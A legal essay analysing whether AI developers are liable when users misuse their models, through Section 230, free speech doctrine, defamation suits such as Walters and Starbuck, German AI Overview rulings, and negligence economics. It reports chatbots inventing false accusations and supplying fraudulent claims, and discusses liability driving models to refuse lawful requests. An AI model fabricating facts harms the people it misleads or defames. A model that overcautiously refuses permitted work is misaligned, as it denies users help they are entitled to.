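Correcting a user's grammar changes the words but usually not what makes them unlawful. Kozinski wrote in Roommates.com that a website can correct the spelling in a user's post and keep its protection, but not if it removes the "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a piece of art. If the fraudster wrote the whole letter and the app fixed only his mistakes, the developer has a good defence. That defence would probably hold even if the pensioner would have thrown away a badly spelled letter, because the corrections made the letter more persuasive but did not make it fraudulent. The defence would be weaker if the app had changed "good returns" to "guaranteed returns".

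Section 230 is hardest for a developer to invoke when the model composes a letter from a short request. Suppose a fraudster asks for a warm letter inviting a retired woman to invest in the Harbour Fund, a fictitious fund said to pay 12% a year. The model adds that the fund has never had a losing year and invents a retired teacher who is delighted with her returns. The fraudster supplied the lie about the 12%, but Section 230 should not protect the developer for the sentences about the fund's history and the teacher, because the model supplied those.

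The result might change if the fraudster had typed in every false claim and asked only for a friendlier tone. The model's work would then be closer to correcting grammar, even though it had rewritten every line. So a developer that trains its model not to invent facts improves its chances of immunity under Section 230. That training would not necessarily make the model less useful for fraud, because a fraudster can invent the facts himself.

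### Deployers, downloads and safety training

The small firm that runs the app may have a better Section 230 defence than the developer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley suggest that a company that merely hosts another company's model probably has immunity even if the model's developer does not, because the host did not create the output. According to GZERO Media, Lemley has said that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, who may then have a claim against its developer. If Section 230 protected the host, the pensioner would instead have to sue the developer directly.

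But the small firm did more than host, because it wrote the app's standing instructions. An instruction to use polite English probably would not matter, but one to include customer testimonials in every investment letter might, because the firm has no reason to think real testimonials exist.

The developer of an open-weight model might not qualify for the defence. Section 230 protects services that give multiple users access to a server, and someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer does not need anyone's server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think a developer could qualify by making a small change, such as having the model check the time online. However, a court might not be persuaded by a feature that serves no other purpose.

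Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley also worry that Section 230 discourages safety training. A developer that pays contractors to write careful answers looks more like a company creating its own content, whereas one that relies on ratings from ordinary users can say that the content came from them. The Prodigy case raised a similar problem, because the service made its legal position worse by moderating. The disincentive is probably small, though. They think that even a model without safety training would often lack immunity, so a developer gives up little by adding it.

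### Advertisements written by AI

The US rulings closest to the pensioner's case concern investment fraud on Facebook. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over fraudulent advertisements that used his likeness. A federal trial court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, accepting that Meta might have contributed to the illegality by adjusting how the advertisements looked so that more people would respond. That reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, since making a fraudulent advertisement more eye-catching does not make it more unlawful.

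*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) was more directly about writing. The plaintiffs lost money after advertisements on Facebook and Instagram drew them into a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings to the people they have persuaded. The plaintiffs alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional text and images to go with an advertiser's message.

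In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. He accepted that Meta's software would not have produced the ad wording without the fraudsters' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog). This directly answers the argument that users create whatever they ask for. Goldman suggests that, on one reading, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes.

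The ruling has limits as a precedent. It came from a single trial judge, who had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so nobody proved that Meta's tool had written the false statements. Meta also showed the advertisements to the victims, whereas the developer of the letter-writing model gave the letter to the fraudster, who sent it himself. That difference could help the developer argue that it did not cause the harm, but it does not change who wrote the letter.

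Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's claim that it had not known about the fraud. He thought even a "cursory look" at the advertisements would have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software, not people, had reviewed them. Seeborg answered that giving the job to a program did not allow Meta to plead ignorance. Goldman objects that the judge did not properly consider when a machine can be said to know something.

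That objection matters for the pensioner because knowledge is the weakest part of her aiding and abetting claim. If an automated scan counts as knowledge, a developer that scans every request would be treated as knowing about many frauds. That would help her claim but give developers more reason not to monitor.

The case ended in June 2026 under a 1998 federal statute unrelated to AI. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling publicly traded shares. The plaintiffs had defeated Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements. Seeborg reasoned that if that was true, the lawsuit was about Meta's own false statements, and the Act applied. Another judge dismissed two similar lawsuits against Meta on the same ground in July. The Act should not bar the pensioner's lawsuit, which is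 an individual claim over a fund that does not exist.

On the day of his first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of fraud. Two Florida financial advisers had sued after fraudsters used their likenesses in advertisements to sell a stock. They complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, not that Meta had helped to write them. Seeborg followed *Dyroff* and held that Section 230 protected Meta. He accepted that Meta's tools might have helped the fraud succeed, but said the fraudsters alone had decided to impersonate the advisers.

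*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advisers later dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp group chats. Meta called the concession "fatal" and asked Seeborg to end the case permanently.

The two rulings give plaintiffs' lawyers a strong reason to look for an AI tool that wrote something. Software that removes a post adds nothing to it, so the rulings are also consistent with *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which the same federal court held that X did not lose Section 230's protection by using AI to moderate posts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) suggests that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the statute at this early stage of a lawsuit.

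### Why developers have not used the defence

Chatbot developers have rarely invoked Section 230 as a defense. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that no defendant had materially raised it in a case about AI-generated text by April 2026. That claim overlooks *Bouck*, decided three weeks earlier, but it seems right about chatbots.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary defamation law, and won. Tran thinks the company wanted to avoid a ruling that a chatbot's output is not speech at all, which might also have taken away its First Amendment defence.

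This is a guess about OpenAI's motives. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, so OpenAI could not easily have named another information content provider. Losing on that point would have given later plaintiffs a precedent to cite, and OpenAI did not need the defence to win. Relying on Section 230 also sits in tension with a First Amendment defence, because the developer has to say that the words belong to someone else, while its free speech argument is stronger if they are its own.

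Character.AI, a chatbot company, did not raise Section 230 in a lawsuit over its product either. An interviewee in Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work. The omission is some evidence of their lawyers' views, but it does not bind any court.

### Proposals to change the statute

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection for claims involving the use or provision of generative AI. According to the American Action Forum, critics argued that the bill would harm innovation and American competitiveness. It did not become law. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley say the proposal implies that Section 230 may already cover AI. The proposal is weak evidence of that, because legislators often propose bills to settle a legal question even when they have no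 doubt about the answer themselves.

A better objection is that the bill was too broad. A claim can "involve" generative AI even if the AI did nothing wrong, for example, when software corrects the spelling in a libellous post. On a panel that Hiroki describes, Miers warned that a blanket rule against protecting AI could affect how websites rank, sort and edit other people's content. The material contribution test already separates such uses from the pensioner's letter, though less predictably than a statute could.

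Perault considered changes in the opposite direction, such as deleting "in part" from the definition so that only someone wholly responsible for the information would be its provider. He thought this would protect developers too much, but it might not protect them at all. If the fraudster and the developer each had a part in the letter, neither would be wholly responsible for it, so the developer could not say that it came from "another information content provider". Perault also considered an explicit exemption for models that answer users' queries. He preferred a temporary immunity of about two years, during which researchers would study what models produce and what harm results. He did not expect Congress to adopt any of these changes.

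### The German cases

German courts have already decided cases about AI-generated answers. In Germany, a search engine is ordinarily liable for an unlawful page in its results only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, which is close to the rule Zeran sought and the Fourth Circuit rejected. A company that is responsible for the content as its own can be liable without that notice.

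In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publishing house together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with the links, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to PPC Land, the overview had connected the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained through its lawyer, by email and through Google's online form, but similar text appeared again in February.

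The publisher and a related company sued, and a Munich court ruled mainly in their favour on May 28. The editorial headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), classify AI overviews as the search engine's own content, which the protections for hosts and search engines do not cover. The court noted that the overview used its own words and structure, but gave most weight to the fact that none of the linked pages contained the false claims. It also reasoned, much as Volokh does, that the victims could not sue the pages' writers, who had never made the claims.

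*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. It ordered Google to stop repeating most of the contested statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal.

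A US court applying the material contribution test would probably also treat those statements as Google's own. The two countries might differ when Google accurately summarizes a false page. Section 230 would probably protect Google in the United States. In Munich, the publisher could still argue that the summary used Google's own words and structure, but the publisher could sue the page's author, and Google would not have invented anything.

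Other German courts have reached compatible results, and Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes them as converging. A Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. A court in Hamm reached a similar conclusion under competition law and allowed an appeal that will take the question to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) is more cautious and treats the Munich decision and a Berlin decision from a few days later as part of an emerging debate.

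The Munich overview case is of little help on misuse, because nobody had asked Google to lie about the publisher. An earlier Munich ruling, against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, is more helpful. According to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a model's operator is liable for output that infringes copyright because the operator controls the act. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt is not enough. Fraud differs greatly from copyright infringement, and the case has gone to a higher court. If German judges applied the same idea to fraud, the operator would remain responsible for a letter that its model wrote from a one-line request, but perhaps not for one that the fraudster could get only by jailbreaking the model.

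## Whether generated text is protected speech, and whose, 2023 to 2026

If the Section 230 defence fails because the model wrote the letter, the developer can still argue that the First Amendment protects what the model wrote. The First Amendment restricts governments, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also applies when a court awards damages for speech under state law. The developer can therefore raise this defence in the pensioner's private lawsuit as well as against a statute about chatbots.

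Judges and lawyers often conflate three questions: whether generated text counts as speech, who is speaking, and whether people have a right to receive the text even if nobody is speaking. Software has no constitutional rights, so a person or company must hold any right to speak. A developer that cannot show it was speaking might still win by relying on its users' right to read.

### The case for protection

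Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment covers generated text. They accept that a program has no rights of its own but say its creators do. A developer influences a model's answers through training, and Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, likens developers to publishers, whose protection has never depended on the owner reading every page.

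In a discussion on the website of FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, one speaker made a similar argument from the phrase "freedom of the press". The speaker said it means that Benjamin Franklin is free to operate the machine, not that the machine itself is free.

Lemley and colleagues expect users' rights to matter more than creators' rights. Users want to read the model's output, and they use the model to express themselves, much as they use a camera. If a state banned apps from writing letters that criticise the governor, the ban would plainly suppress political speech, even though no engineer chose the words of any particular letter. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that the alternative to protection is to let the government decide what a model may answer.

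### The case against protection

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that when a model generates text, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. A video game's maker designs it to tell a particular story, whereas a general-purpose model's developer designs it to produce almost any idea or opinion, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would accept. On this view, a model's answers no more express the developer's thoughts than a child's remarks express her parents'. The user isn't the speaker either, he adds, because asking a question doesn't make the answer the user's own speech.

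Lawfare describes two other arguments for the same conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the most advanced models have no intent to communicate and so produce no speech.

Certainty is a doubtful requirement. The Dadaist Tristan Tzara recommended making poems by drawing cut-up words from a bag, and a government that banned such poems would surely violate the First Amendment. Salib could answer that the poet makes the poem his own by publishing it. But the fraudster likewise makes a generated letter his own speech by reading and sending it, whatever it was when the model produced it. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot's private advice than for text that a user adopts and sends to someone else.

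In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts examine how closely a model's output is connected to people, by asking what share of the training data people wrote and how much the user's instructions shaped the output. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots pass this test. The test seems awkward, though, because developers increasingly train models on text from other models, and it is hard to see why criticism of the governor should lose its protection for that reason.

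Salib is mainly concerned about safety laws. A law that forbids models from explaining how to make a pathogen restricts text because of its content, and if that text is fully protected, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He would still give generated text some protection, because the Constitution also covers listening and tools that help people speak, though under less demanding tests. Both sides would probably strike down the ban on criticising the governor, and they disagree mostly about how much justification a safety law needs.

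### The right to receive text

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the statute's effect on the addressees, so it did not have to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights.

Salib's best reply is that people wrote the propaganda, and a right to receive somebody's speech does not necessarily include a right to receive text from a machine. But the reader loses much the same thing in both cases. A state that stops people from asking a chatbot about abortion law keeps the same information from them as one that confiscates pamphlets about it. Lemley and colleagues have the better argument here, at least when someone wants the text to learn or think.

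This right to receive speech is less useful to a developer when someone misuses its model. The fraudster who requested the letter has no right to receive help with a fraud. The pensioner also received it, but fraud law exists to protect listeners like her. The developer's better argument concerns the app's honest users, because a developer that had to pay for every misuse would block many of their letters too. The Supreme Court protected the bookseller in *Smith v. California* for a similar reason. This reasoning supports requiring some fault before a developer has to pay, but not complete immunity.

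### Books and magazines that led to harm

The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so the fraudster could not use it as a defense. The developer's position is less clear, because the pensioner is suing it for helping with someone else's fraud or failing to prevent it. If the user lures her somewhere with generated text and beats her, the text may be lawful, as a friendly invitation to lunch would be. Courts have faced similar problems with printed works.

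They usually start from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. General encouragement to commit a crime some day does not meet this test.

*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old boy who died after apparently imitating a dangerous sexual practice that the magazine had described, with warnings not to try it. A jury awarded damages to his mother and to the friend who found him. The Fifth Circuit reversed the award because the article was not incitement under *Brandenburg*.

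*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms and then needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It said software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product, so either side in a chatbot lawsuit could cite the case.

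The best precedent for plaintiffs is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and James Perry followed much of its advice when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland. Paladin conceded, when it asked for judgment before trial, that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the families from suing Paladin for aiding and abetting. The concession was crucial because the court thought a publisher who merely foresaw a crime might have a constitutional defence.

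In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld damages against a magazine for negligence, without proof of intent. The magazine had run an advertisement headed "Gun for Hire", which a man used to have his business partner killed. The court reasoned that the advertisement's wording made the danger to the public obvious. That reasoning could apply when a user tells the app that he wants to lure an old woman to an empty house and hurt her. However, the advertisement in *Braun* was commercial speech, which gets less protection.

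Chatbots also differ from books in ways that favour plaintiffs. Every reader of *Hit Man* got the same advice, so a court could not keep it from murderers without also keeping it from novelists and curious readers. A model can refuse one user and still answer others. When a user has described his plan, the model's reply is also more like talking with an accomplice than reading a book.

### Intent when nobody chose the words

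If an employee of the small firm knew the plan and wrote the invitation himself, he would be an accomplice, and the First Amendment would not protect him. When a model writes it, perhaps nobody at either company has seen the request. In 2023, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley saw this lack of intent as a central difficulty for liability. A developer is very unlikely to concede intent, as Paladin did, and its rules against violence suggest the opposite intent. A strict intent requirement would therefore protect the developer of a general-purpose model against almost every claim of this kind, even when a person who wrote the same words would be liable.

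A court could solve this by not looking for a guilty mind. Grimmelmann's annotated reading list, *AI and Defamation*, includes an article in which Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. A judge who took this approach would ask what a reasonable person in the same conversation would have understood and done. That fits negligence well, but it removes the state-of-mind requirement that protected publishers such as Hustler.

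Courts could instead look at what the developer's employees knew. Volokh argues, in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, that even where the law requires knowing or reckless falsehood, a company might be liable if it is told that its software regularly repeats a specific false statement and fails to take prompt and reasonable steps. This rule makes sense for defamation because the victim can identify the false statement and ask the company to stop repeating it. It does little for the pensioner, who discovers the fraud only after paying.

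### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first federal judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did so in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Sewell had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He shot himself in February 2024, moments after receiving a message from the chatbot, according to court filings described in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. The case concerned harm to a user, not misuse, but a developer could raise the same free speech defence in a misuse case.

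Character Technologies relied on cases like *Herceg*. It argued that courts had "consistently" dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, as quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The company also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to talk to the chatbots. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011.

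Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims on May 21, 2025. The Free Speech Center reports that she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But in her view the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had to show how the chatbot resembled other media that the First Amendment protects, not just list those media. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage".

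Some reports described the ruling as broader than it was. Courthouse News wrote that Conway had said language models "are not speech", but she had left the question open. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she put the words "at this stage" in a heading. The post also calls it strange that the company could assert its users' rights without claiming to be a publisher itself. The order does not explain what users have a right to receive if the chatbot's words turn out not to be speech.

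Conway's ruling on product liability was limited too, though one headline read *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The Ninth Circuit drew much the same line in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline.

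A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an immediate appeal, partly because people use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. In its summary of the brief, FIRE says that Conway broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was mistaken.

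FIRE's point about timing is persuasive, because a company facing years of litigation to establish a free speech defence may restrict its chatbot instead. But this defence would not necessarily have ended Garcia's lawsuit. Even if every message was protected speech, a claim that the app should have checked a child's age might have survived.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow is contesting that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

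### *Walters* and the other defamation suits

Courts have mostly decided defamation suits without asking whether generated text is speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, refused to dismiss Walters's lawsuit in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). She ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence.

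Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Cason gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he admitted he had not believed the summary.

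Cason also found that Walters could not prove fault. He had argued, in effect, that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations, and she answered that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it took. She held that he was not entitled to any damages either, because he had suffered no actual loss and had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

The part of the ruling about warnings depends heavily on Riehl being a sceptical journalist who could check the real complaint. That part would not help a developer much in a misuse case, because the victim never sees the warning.

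Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success so far. He first sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. That case was settled, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He then sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape and a false claim that he had been convicted of assault. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case in July.

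Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had evidence about who read the statement and which warnings they saw, while she had only a complaint. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A court must find that state of mind in the employees responsible for the publication, not in the company as a whole. Starbuck said he had written to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared, and Adams thought the letters might have reached those employees.

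Some of her reasoning shows how little a plaintiff has to allege in Delaware. Starbuck relied on output from Google's AI, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams answered that the claims were at least possible. The letters are much better evidence than these claims, which are probably made up. A language model ordinarily has no access to data on how many people have received an answer, and no reliable information about its developer's motives.

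Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the decision as one of the latest rulings on an unsettled technology. But Google assumed for this motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams did not have to decide that point.

A federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar case continue in September 2026. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google had argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from reading the overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended complaint adds statements from as late as September 28, more than a year after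 Keene first complained. If he proves that those statements appeared, his case will test Volokh's view that a company can become liable by ignoring a specific complaint.

Other suits have moved slowly or ended without a ruling on the main issues. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Bing conflated an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. A judge sent that case to arbitration. The case brought by Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $100 million from Google, returned to state court in January 2026. Volokh's running count of such lawsuits in the United States had reached nine in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*.

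### Someone else's words or the developer's own

In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) calls on US courts to hold the companies accountable. One version of this complaint is that developers call generated text someone else's under Section 230 but their own under the First Amendment.

This is partly true, but few developers have made both arguments about the same text, since chatbot companies have rarely relied on Section 230. In a looser example, xAI sued a user over allegedly illegal images in July 2026 and, the same month, challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology as unconstitutional. Masnick, who strongly dislikes Grok's image tools, thinks xAI has a good case against the ban because the law is far too broad. The two lawsuits are compatible because a user can be responsible for an illegal image even if a statute also bans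 lawful ones.

Developers can reply that Section 230 immunity depends on who created or developed the information, while a First Amendment claim depends on whether the law restricts expression. A company can have a First Amendment right to distribute words it did not write, as the bookseller did in *Smith v. California*. Under *Moody*, a platform's choice of which posts to show can be expressive even though users wrote the posts. A developer that relies on its users' right to read does not have to name a speaker.

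This reply works well for a chatbot that selects and quotes other people's web pages. It works less well for the letter, because to use Section 230 the developer would have to say that it contributed nothing to the false claims, which contradicts the argument that its training choices made those claims an expression of its own judgment. A court may let a defendant plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, but it will not accept both accounts of where the same sentence came from. Relying on users' rights avoids the contradiction, but the user in this case is a fraudster.

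Plaintiffs face a similar difficulty. Starbuck needs the court to treat Google's output as a meaningful statement that Google published. If he also argued that the output is not speech, he would have to explain how something can be libel without being speech. Garcia could avoid this problem because she claimed that a product was defective, and a defective product can injure people whether or not its output is speech.

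The Munich court answered both questions in the way least favourable to a developer. It treated Google's AI overview as Google's own content and, according to the security company JetStream, gave the overview's words weaker free speech protection than a person's, because they reflect commercial and operational logic rather than anyone's convictions.

Volokh's position is probably the most consistent. He says in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, but he thinks the First Amendment generally does. On this view, a developer is roughly like a newspaper that writes its own articles. It has no special immunity and is liable for defamation when it is at fault, but a court cannot punish it merely because a reader misused what it wrote. The pensioner would still have to show that the developer knew about the fraud.

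## Who can prevent misuse and who can pay for it, 2023 to 2026

If a court rejects the Section 230 and free speech defences, it still has to decide whether the developer should pay for someone else's fraud. Economists who study accident law judge each liability rule by how it would change people's behaviour. On that view, the main purpose of making a company pay the victim is to encourage it to prevent further fraud.

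### The cheapest precaution

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than paying for the harm.

A fraudster can prevent his fraud more cheaply than anyone else can, by not committing it. But if he has only $2,000, a judgment for $100,000 deters him no more than a judgment for $2,000. Many wrongdoers have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, or hide well enough that nobody can collect from them. Prison may deter some of them, but for damages to help prevent the harm, someone else has to be liable.

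Who should prevent misuse depends on the precaution. A developer can train its model once to refuse a type of request, whereas a thousand deployers would each have to build their own filter. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues on these grounds that some risks, such as prohibited content, are better handled in the model. But the small firm that deploys the model still has to notice when one customer generates two hundred similar letters. Even a pensioner who receives one of those letters, offering a fake investment fund, could check whether the fund exists, though the fraudster probably chose her because he expected her not to.

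When several parties can each reduce the harm from misuse, a rule that exempts one of them from liability gives that party little reason to reduce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this point from the work of the economist Steven Shavell. This is a good argument against holding only the developer liable, and also against never holding it liable.

Shavell also distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. He drives carefully, so he isn't negligent, but every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Under strict liability he would have to pay for any injury he caused, so he would take the long route only if the view was worth the added risk. Similarly, a developer that doubles its free accounts may double the fraud committed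 with its model without being any less careful.

Weil argues that negligence law cannot reach the decision to release a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reasoning answers Weil's argument about models that should never have been released, but it doesn't help much with a useful model whose total harm grows gradually as more people sign up.

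### Counting the lawful users

The P × L > B test for negligence is called the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. Suppose a fraud filter costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm from misuse from $10 million to $4 million. The filter is worth buying because it prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million.

Now suppose the filter also blocks honest letters that were worth $5 million to the people who wanted them. The full cost is

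$2m + $5m = $7m

which is more than the $6 million of harm it prevents, so society is better off without it. The filter is worth having only if it costs lawful users less than $4 million.

The developer bears only part of its users' loss. Most users pay a flat fee and will stay, so suppose the developer loses only $1 million in revenue. Its choice then depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | If the filter blocks only fraud | If it also costs lawful users $5m |
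|---|---|---|
| No liability | Leaves it out, a mistake | Leaves it out, correctly |
| Negligence | Installs it, correctly | Leaves it out, correctly |
| Strict liability | Installs it, correctly | Installs it, a mistake |

Under strict liability, the developer would spend $2 million and lose $1 million in revenue to avoid $6 million in damages. These figures illustrate Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that developers do not capture. Negligence does best in the table because I have assumed that the judge and jury measure everything correctly.

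In a real trial, the jury might wrongly find the developer negligent because it sees the injured woman but not the people whose honest letters the missing filter would have blocked. Ramakrishnan accepts that such errors, and the cost of litigation, would make developers too cautious under negligence as well. He suggests judges could respond by dismissing more weak claims before trial.

### Refusals, small developers and open weights

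Overly cautious developers would make their models refuse more questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to hurt themselves, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for everyone else.

He also points to vaccines, which lawsuits probably drove from the American market until Congress protected their makers. Congress also set up a fund for people injured by vaccines, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests similar pooled funds for AI. The vaccine fund pays roughly 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the pensioner without a long dispute over whose software did what. But if every developer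 paid the same levy, none would save money by building a better filter.

Proposals to protect AI developers often don't include a fund to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor from tort claims over user misuse for developers that join a system of private oversight. Claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws could still go ahead. A milder version would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That might change little, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless.

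Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that blocking state rules would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier has a point about cost, since a legal defence that Google could easily afford could put a start-up out of business, but people harmed through a small company's model are no less injured.

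One way around this is to exempt small companies from the strictest rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would impose strict liability only on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only for catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion in property damage. The amount of computation is easy to check, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as developers learn to train capable models with less.

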